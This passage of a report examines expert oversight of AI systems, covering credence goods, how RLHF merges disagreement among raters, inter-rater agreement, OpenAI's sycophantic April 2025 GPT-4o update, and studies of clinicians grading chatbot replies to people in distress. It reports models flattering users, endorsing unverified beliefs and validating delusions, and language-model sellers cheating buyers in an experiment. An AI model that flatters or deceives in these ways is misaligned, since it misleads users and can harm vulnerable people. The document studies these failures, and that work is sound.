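# Expert Oversight of AI Systems When the People Affected Cannot Judge the Outputs

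## What an expert can supply when the people affected cannot judge

In expert oversight of AI systems, people with special knowledge judge what a system produces because the people affected cannot. For instance, doctors grade chatbots' medical answers, and mathematicians check machine-written proofs. An expert proxy is an expert who judges in place of the affected public, meaning everyone who bears the consequences of a system, whether or not they use it. Drug regulators and building inspectors have long done the same kind of work.

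A patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The standard advice is to avoid combining the two drugs, because together they raise the risk of serious bleeding. If the chatbot said a few days of ibuprofen would do no harm, she might take it and find that her knee improved and she didn't bleed, as often happens even with a risky combination. She still would not know whether the answer was right. She would not know if she did bleed, either, since people on warfarin sometimes bleed anyway. And if the chatbot had wrongly told her to avoid a harmless painkiller, she would have put up with the sore knee and never found out about the mistake.

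### Credence goods

Economists would call a product like this answer a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot be sure of its quality even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term, adding a class to an older list by the economist Phillip Nelson. On that list, clothes are a search good because a buyer can inspect them before paying, and wine is an experience good because a buyer learns its quality by drinking it.

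The standard example is car repair. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates the 1973 argument that a car owner can see whether the car runs again but cannot tell whether all the repairs were necessary. Because the mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, the mechanic always has an incentive to recommend too much work.

The patient's case differs a little from the car owner's. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use the term "credence goods" in two ways. Some use it only for cases like the car owner's, where the buyer does not know what he needs but does feel the benefit of what he gets. Others use it for goods like organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, where the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell, even after eating it, whether he got it. The patient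 is closer to the tuna buyer, because she wants a true answer and cannot check whether she received one.

This kind of ignorance seems to have real effects. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. We would expect such a gap if knowing more protected people, but it is not a clean measure of unnecessary operations, because doctors' families may also differ from other people in their health or their willingness to have surgery.

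Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 936 participants played buyers and sellers in a market for a credence good. In some versions, buyers could verify what the seller had provided, though not whether they had needed it. In others, the seller was liable for providing something good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Theory predicted that either rule would make the market work, but liability helped a great deal and verifiability hardly at all. The patient can read every word of the chatbot's answer but is no better off for it. Liability would help her more, but it requires an expert who can show that the answer was wrong.

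Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, repeated this sort of experiment with language models as the sellers. When models played both sides and no liability rule applied, no transactions succeeded, because the sellers priced aggressively and consistently tried to cheat, and the buyers stayed away. Giving the models an objective that included other people's welfare reduced the cheating. When human sellers could choose their model's objective and buyers could see the choice, the market became much more efficient. These results may not carry over to the warfarin question. A mechanic earns money by selling an unneeded part, but a chatbot's maker earns nothing extra from a wrong answer about ibuprofen, and honest error is the more likely problem. The maker does gain from answers that users like, however, and users' approval is a poor guide to the quality of a credence good.

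Dulleck and Kerschbamer list several remedies, including separating the diagnosis from the sale, as when doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacies sell them. An expert proxy is a remedy of that kind. It works to the extent that the expert is separate from the seller, but AI developers often recruit and pay the graders. The people affected also still have to decide which expert to believe, which is especially hard when outside evaluators see evidence the public cannot.

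### Four things an expert may supply

Experts can do several different jobs when they judge in people's place, and how to check whether they did well depends on the job.

| What the expert supplies | In the warfarin example | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of fact or quality | Is it safe to take these two drugs together? | The truth |
| A prediction of what people want | Would patients like a one-line answer or a full explanation? | Stated preferences |
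| A judgement of what people would want if they understood | Would patients accept a small added risk of bleeding for a better night's sleep, once they grasped how small and how serious it was? | Informed preferences |
| A decision on people's behalf | Should the chatbot answer such questions at all, or send everyone to a pharmacist? | Authorisation by the people affected, or by someone entitled to act for them |

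The comparison of the nine cases that follow rests on these four roles.

Judgements of fact are the easiest to defend. Whether ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and clinical data can show that a pharmacist is wrong about it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026), a philosophical paper on the role of people who rate AI outputs, treats whether a model has a medication dose right as a question of this kind. Raters for such questions should therefore be chosen for their knowledge. Judgements of quality are less objective, because whether an answer is complete or clear depends partly on who is reading it.

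Expert knowledge is less useful for predicting what people want. An experienced pharmacist may have a good idea whether patients prefer short answers, but one could also ask the patients, and their replies are the standard for judging the pharmacist's guess. Those replies are their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want given the information they now have. Coyne allows that some raters may be unusually good at detecting a community's views, but still treats a representative sample as the default way to learn them.

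Experts often make a bolder claim about informed preferences, which are what people want after they have understood the matter and had time to consider it. The pharmacist concedes that patients say they want a plain yes or no, but claims they would want the warning if they understood what a stomach bleed is like. This may well be true, but it is also a convenient belief for an expert, because any disagreement from the public then looks like ignorance. Researchers can test the claim by explaining the matter to a group of ordinary patients, giving them time to consider it, and then asking what they want. This costs far more than a survey, and somebody still has to choose what to tell the patients. Coyne writes about a community's existing beliefs and preferences and has no separate category for experts who speak for informed preferences, but experts claim this role often enough that it needs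 its own test.

People who agree on all the pharmacology can still disagree about whether a chatbot should answer questions about drug interactions at all. Refusing protects some patients but leaves others, who would never have gone to a pharmacist, with no information. In Coyne's account, people have the authority to decide such questions because of who they are, whereas evidence counts because of what they say. On this view, raters could acquire that authority if they were a random or representative selection of the population and the company had agreed to defer to them. A panel of specialists is not representative and is not meant to be, so its authority would have to come from somewhere else. The dispute behind OpenAI's well-being council is about whether knowledge alone can provide it.

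### How ratings get into a model

Developers use human ratings both to train a model and to test it. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which addresses the problem that a language model trained only to continue text will produce bad text as readily as good. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the pooled choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer, including answers no human has seen. Then they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

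The mathematics of the usual version shows what happens to disagreement. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all 100 people lean mildly towards A and sometimes waver, or 70 firmly want A and 30 firmly want B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The method assumes one true scale of reward, which people's choices reflect with some noise. When raters really differ, it merges their views by a rule that nobody chose and few can see.

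If 70 raters without special training prefer the reassuring answer to the warfarin question and 30 pharmacists prefer the warning, training rewards reassurance, and the model may learn to give reassuring answers about other drugs too.

Hiring more lay raters would not necessarily help. Conitzer and colleagues argue that wider input should generally make feedback more accurate on questions of truth as well as fairer, and Condorcet's jury theorem supports this. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Raters who find a fluent wrong answer more convincing than a hedged right one will be right less than half the time, so adding more of them makes the majority less reliable.

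In considering who should rate an AI system's outputs, Conitzer and colleagues begin with the stakeholder population, meaning everyone the system will affect. Nobody can ask all of these people, so the paper suggests a representative sample, chosen with the methods that organisers of citizens' assemblies use. Stakeholders might instead vote for representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Before the paper, developers had mostly found raters through crowdwork and outsourcing services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, and Conitzer and colleagues call for much more thought about how raters are chosen. Their proposals are good ways to learn what people want, and perhaps to confer authority. They help much less with factual questions that most people cannot judge, because a representative sample of patients would understand warfarin and ibuprofen about as poorly as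 the one patient did.

Some raters have represented an AI system's designers rather than the public or the truth. Coyne calls this role extension. The raters answer as they think the designers would, which saves the designers time. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as "aligning to our preferences", and when hiring raters they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, a team at Anthropic instead let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

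The instructions can blur the roles further. OpenAI's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne remarks that a rater cannot tell from this whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or a personal view. The proposed solution is to give each quality its own raters and instructions. People who know about drugs would check the dose, and a sample of the public would say whether a joke is offensive. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each score when combining them.

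Better models have strengthened the case for using experts to judge facts. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that existing reward models outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the highest-quality ratings can improve them further. It also notes that people with the expertise to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire.

Experts are also hard to keep involved. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks, with one of the researchers embedded in it, while it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. Eighteen teaching specialists supplied just over 130 practice dialogues. That was too few to train on, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style and, short of time, did not check them directly. Specialists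 also helped write the marking scheme for the chatbot's answers in three 90-minute workshops. The team then asked specialists to do the marking, which meant reading each conversation, working out which criteria applied, and giving a rating with a reason. This quickly proved too tedious, and the developers took over, alongside an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other AI systems. This was a single small project at one university, but the pressures on it were ordinary. "Evaluated with experts" can mean that experts wrote the marking scheme but did not do most of the marking.

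### Who counts as an expert

Papers on machine learning often call people experts without saying what qualifies them. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 publications about building machine-learning systems that had phrases such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles. Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert, and in 29 of those, Díaz and Smith could not infer a definition from the rest of the text. The criteria they did find were most often a degree, a certificate or a job, and less often years of experience. In one paper, the "experts in biology" who tried out the system were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

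The review covers only papers with expertise in the title, where one would expect more care with the word than usual. But some of the papers date from the 1990s and 2000s, well before anyone was grading chatbots, and practice may have improved since. The problem is still easy to see in the warfarin case, where a dermatologist, a family doctor and a hospital pharmacist are all "medical experts" but the pharmacist is probably the one to ask.

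What the experts did matters as much as who they were. Mostly they labelled data or supplied facts. Díaz and Smith found only four instances in which experts helped to formulate the problem by deciding what the system should predict and how people should use it. An expert who only labels data answers questions that somebody else chose, and choosing those questions involves a good part of the value judgement. If the form covers only accuracy and politeness, a pharmacist who thinks the real danger is patients skipping their check-ups has nowhere to record that concern.

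The papers also seldom looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certification, which leaves out the people best placed to know some facts. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, a philosophical argument that only people in a given situation can reliably foresee certain ways a decision will hurt them. Someone who has taken warfarin for ten years may know a great deal about which warnings patients ignore, even if they know nothing about how the drug interacts with ibuprofen.

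### When experts agree

When the truth can't be established, or would take too much work to establish for every answer, researchers tend to measure how often the experts agree with each other. The raw percentage can be badly misleading. Suppose two graders read the same 100 chatbot answers and each flags 10 as unsafe, but they flag only 2 of the same answers. Each has flagged 8 answers that the other passed, so they disagree on 16. They agree on the other 84, which gives 84% agreement even though most of the answers each grader flagged were passed by the other.

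Now suppose each had picked 10 answers out of a hat. Both would flag a given answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would agree on about 82 answers out of 100 without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

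A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. At 0.11, these two graders agree very little about what counts as an unsafe answer. They flagged two of the same answers, and would have been expected to share one by chance. For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for clarity, researchers often report an intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders and noise.

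Low agreement on a question of fact is a sign of error, because when two graders contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because graders can share the same errors, as two pharmacists might if they learned from the same outdated textbook.

Agreement between raters means something different on questions of preference. Coyne argues that kappa and similar measures are unsuitable where raters represent a population's views or exercise authority on its behalf, since there is no reason to expect a population to agree. If a third of patients want long explanations, raters who represent patients should split too, and a developer who drops the dissenters to raise kappa discards some of the views the raters were there to report.

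Agreement within a group can also hide a difference between groups. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined preference data that included MultiPref, a dataset whose makers had hired both ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts to compare answers. The two pools differed widely over individual answers, but ranking the models by either pool's labels gave the same order in both of the datasets the paper used. Someone who only needs to know which of a few models is best could apparently save money by hiring the crowd. Training, however, uses the labels on individual answers, where the pools disagree. The paper also compared three LLM judges with the two pools. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points, so a developer who replaces experts with such a judge to save money may be getting something closer to lay opinion.

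## The 2025 ChatGPT update that users liked and testers doubted

A product's own users are the cheapest source of lay opinion because they rate its answers for free. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath an answer, and in April 2025 OpenAI used those clicks to help train an update of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model was too sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated users excessively. Such a model might praise a hopeless business plan, or assure someone who has behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

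### How the update reached users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on a weighted mix of reward signals. They measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behavior. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

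A small increase in the weight given to users' approval can be enough to push a model towards flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.64. If it counts for 30%, those totals are reversed, and training favours the flattering answer.

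OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks.

| Check before release | What it involved | Outcome in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talking to the model at length | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly tests of harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
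| A/B test | A small number of users received the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's formal tests tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of those employees said the update, known internally as HH, had stood out among several candidates in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

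Some testers had a vague doubt about the update, but its scores were good. OpenAI launched it because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

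In its account, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including problems with personality, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce changes to its models, including subtle ones.

### Why users can approve of flattery

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test even if its answers had not improved. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement that came out first, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

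Users' approval would have been a doubtful guide even without this overlap. Someone may enjoy hearing that their idea is brilliant, but they can't tell from that one answer whether the chatbot would have praised any idea, so its praise is in this respect a credence good.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people in the United States recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. The researchers set the model to either endorse or disapprove of what the participant had done. Participants who received endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers higher in quality, trusted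 the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

Some of those participants may have been in the right, in which case the endorsement did them no wrong. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, largely avoid this difficulty. Participants imagined themselves in disputes from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the person asking to be at fault. Endorsement again made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, and across all three experiments it raised ratings of quality by roughly 9 to 15%. However, the alternative to endorsement was always disapproval, so part of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking a scolding. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because they had found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

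The other person in the quarrel also belongs to the affected public, because they bear the consequences of the advice, but they never get to give it a thumbs-down.

Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a milder contrast in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, instructed two others to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and gave the fourth no special instructions. On a separate test of factual questions, in which a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the strongly agreeable one.

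Participants nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the version without special instructions. The accuracy figures and the ratings came from different tasks, so they do not show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of the tone in which the model expressed it. Still, a developer who chose among the four versions by their ratings would have rejected the one that best withstood pressure.

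Neither agreeable version, however, scored significantly higher than the one without special instructions, perhaps because that one was already sycophantic. It sided with users' stated views in 72 to 80% of benchmark questions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's advice, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. How much harm flattery does probably depends on what people are asking about.

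*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites an analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In some of them, users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. Other effects may develop too slowly to show up in any single rating. One example is the effect described in the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a study of 12 sessions over three weeks.

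People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. A thumbs-up button may therefore miss flattery partly because it records only whether the user liked the answer. But noticing flattery does not seem to protect people from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a chatbot without changing its effect on them. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. Asking users better questions would therefore do more to improve the ratings than to protect users from flattery.

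### What the testers knew

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account of the update, the software developer Willison (2025) concluded that the biggest mistake was overriding the vibe checks because of automated tests and A/B results. That seems right for this launch, but it is weaker support for a general rule that experts judge chatbots better than users do.

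OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who had internalised the Model Spec, so their main expertise was in how the company wanted its model to behave. In Coyne's terms, this is role extension, in which staff judge as the designers would. The testers were not clinicians, and knowing the company's rules does not replace clinical knowledge when a chatbot is validating someone's delusions. Lay raters of emotional support can also miss this fault. The testers did not represent users either. They detected a departure from OpenAI's intentions, which in this case happened to be better for users than what users had approved.

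It is also unclear how much the testers had worked out. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the remedy depends on what the testers knew. They needed better tests if they sensed a fault but could not name it, or more power over the launch decision if they had named it and the company launched anyway.

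One correct warning is weak evidence that the testers were reliable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and judging the testers' reliability would require knowing how often they had called an update "slightly off" when it turned out fine, and how many bad updates they had let through. They may have let through at least one. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March and had presumably passed a vibe check of its own. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X after HH's release that ChatGPT had become too sycophantic over "the last couple of" updates, which included GG.

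### Rating an answer and scrutinising a system

Users were also better at judging the model after its release than the A/B test suggests. Participants in an A/B test react to their own conversations one at a time, but after the release people could compare replies and ask trick questions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. This user already knew the right answer and so could judge the reply. Complaints of this kind began right away and helped to expose within days what the A/B test had missed, although OpenAI was also watching its own usage data.

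The people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, not a representative sample, and the A/B participants were probably closer to the average. This did not matter much for finding a fault, since one good example can reveal a problem that a thousand satisfied users have missed, but it would matter a great deal for finding out what most users want.

Public scrutiny was also better at catching absurd flattery than mild flattery. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI kept it partly to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They do not tie every case to one version. Still, someone who believes a chatbot's claim that he has discovered a revolutionary formula is unlikely to complain online about flattery.

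### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI soon began to measure sycophancy, the fault it had missed. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. If the same kind of scoring produced both the training signal and the test result, some of that improvement may come from training to the test. But OpenAI also examined a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. This suggests that an A/B test can detect sycophancy if someone examines the answers as well as counting clicks.

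OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and announced an advisory council on well-being the same month. But it was under commercial pressure to make the model more appealing. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and pointed them to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but did not withdraw it until February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

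OpenAI has kept its promise to announce changes reasonably well. Its *Model Release Notes* carry dated entries, including one in August 2026 for a revision of the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle false premises. Evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches on qualitative signals is harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), a launch announcement from March, acknowledges that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks" and presents the update as a response to user feedback. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, give results for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance in simulated conversations, but no score for sycophancy and no verdict from hands-on testers.

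The same is true of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which also records a launch in tension with the promise. One of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments and would investigate the disparity.

As in 2025, OpenAI gave reassuring data from live use more weight than a warning from another source. This time, however, it used the online experiments to look for bad answers, whereas it had used the A/B test to look for satisfied users. It also makes its simulated conversations deliberately harder than ordinary use, and it disclosed the result. But live trials are weak evidence about rare harms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That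 came to 560,000 people, but a trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven such users.

OpenAI does make some launches wait for tests of behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes new alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking ability. It is harder for outsiders to know whether a tester's unease about tone has ever stopped a release, since a model that OpenAI decided not to launch would not get a system card.

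## Clinicians grading chatbot replies to people in distress

The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update were experts in how OpenAI wanted its model to behave. Judging a reply to someone in distress may also require clinical training, because the reply can comfort the person while strengthening a belief that is making them miserable. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister missed her birthday dinner and must hate her. The chatbot can say that this sounds painful, which is fair whatever the sister was thinking. It can mention other reasons people miss dinners. It can also agree that the sister hates her, which it cannot verify.

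### What lay raters miss

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, call these behaviours soothing, reframing and endorsing. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges from other companies then scored nearly 9,000 replies for nine specific behaviours, three under each heading. One endorsing behaviour, for example, is stating another person's motives as fact, as in "They clearly don't respect you." The judges marked whether each behaviour was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4.

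The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default version. The friend version also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite. These shifts in endorsing and reframing were modest, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, but two short sentences of instruction were enough to produce them.

Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to look for the same behaviours. Each read one post with its three replies and filled in a simplified version of the marking scheme, so about three people rated each reply. Two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme independently marked 60 of the same replies. Both annotators marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of these (60%). The lay raters caught 67% of the reframing and 86% of the soothing, though they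 also tended to see soothing where the annotators saw none.

The lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend version averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73. These scores would give a developer no reason to avoid the friend version, and would not show that it was the most likely of the three to agree about the sister.

Unlike a thumbs-up button, the marking scheme included a direct question about endorsement, yet the lay raters still missed two-fifths of the 30 clear cases. With so few cases, the true share that lay raters would catch could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75%. The raters were also reading replies to strangers, and a person in distress might notice more or less than they did. Endorsement is not always a fault, since someone whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that the employer was wrong. Chi and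 colleagues did not follow up with anyone to see whether replies containing endorsement did harm.

The 30 instances were also the easy ones, because both annotators had to agree on them. Across all 60 replies, agreement between the expert annotators (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsing, which was also the behaviour lay raters were worst at spotting.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

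Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much lower agreement. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as psychosis, depression, eating disorders and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four models answered each message, producing 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the marking scheme and discussing practice examples. Each then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

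The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers (how clearly a reply sets out the limits of what a chatbot can do) to 0.295 for active listening. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Even for active listening, differences between the replies accounted for less than a third of the variation in scores.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about most others. When a message raised the risk of encouraging suicidal thoughts, their scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.602 for hallucinations, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give an average difference of 0.67, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44, so the psychiatrists were typically about a point apart. The extra disagreement over suicide was small, though probably not due to chance.

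Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and traced the disagreement to three clinical outlooks. One psychiatrist put safety first and generally passed replies that could not hurt anyone. Another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe reply as a failure if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. The third stressed cultural context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another and a chatbot cannot identify the reader's community. This psychiatrist therefore wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

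The third psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder, which few replies included, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. The psychiatrist who put safety first thought it enough for a reply to avoid posing as therapy and to suggest professional help, and gave 170 replies a 4. The third psychiatrist gave 163 of those 170 a 2.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and that more training would not have removed it. This is convincing for boundaries, because someone who gives the same score 92% of the time and can explain why is applying a rule. The evidence is weaker for the other factors. Each outlook belonged to one person, who described it only after scoring. Nobody scored a reply twice, so the study cannot separate differences of outlook from inconsistency. Agreement was also low on correctness (ICC 0.204), meaning whether a reply fits the clinical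 evidence. Different values do not readily explain that result, and some of those scores may have been wrong.

The paper also describes the harm scores inconsistently, with 5 meaning the best score in one place and the most harm in another. This makes it hard to tell whether the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries saw the most danger in the replies or the least.

### Why some experts agree more than others

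How well experts agree seems to depend on what they have to judge. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication specialists, who also co-wrote the paper, rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another person, not a chatbot, tried to help. The specialists answered 21 questions from four marking schemes, three already published and one new. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the questions, with a median of 0.58.

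They agreed well on whether the helper had given practical advice (0.77) or tried to explore the other person's experience (0.76), both of which are visible in the text. They agreed poorly on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). The same difference may explain the results for soothing and endorsing, since anyone can see whether a reply names a feeling, but deciding whether it treats a doubtful belief as settled requires judging how doubtful the belief is.

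Broad questions can also fail to capture what experts know. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and users rated language models' answers above those of human therapists for clarity, respect and supportiveness. But the therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information, for reasons that those three ratings did not capture.

Training probably helps too. Spring Health, a mental healthcare company, developed VERA-MH to test how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, and ran two trials with clinicians as raters. In the first, reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians received little training and used a marking scheme whose categories were hard to tell apart. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time.

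For the second trial, reported in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) wrote a 30-item form with a definition for each item. They trained six clinicians to use it and gave them feedback after each batch of conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and at least one dissented on about 25% of the ratings. Counted by pairs, as in the first trial, disagreement fell to 17%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.77.

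The company changed the form, the training and the clinicians together, so their separate effects are unknown. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the test, reports that LLM judges agreed with clinicians more when the questions were narrower and the form led raters from one question to the next. The same changes may have helped clinicians agree with each other, and the other studies are consistent with this.

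| Study | Experts | What they judged | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight broad factors of safety and quality | 90-minute session | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
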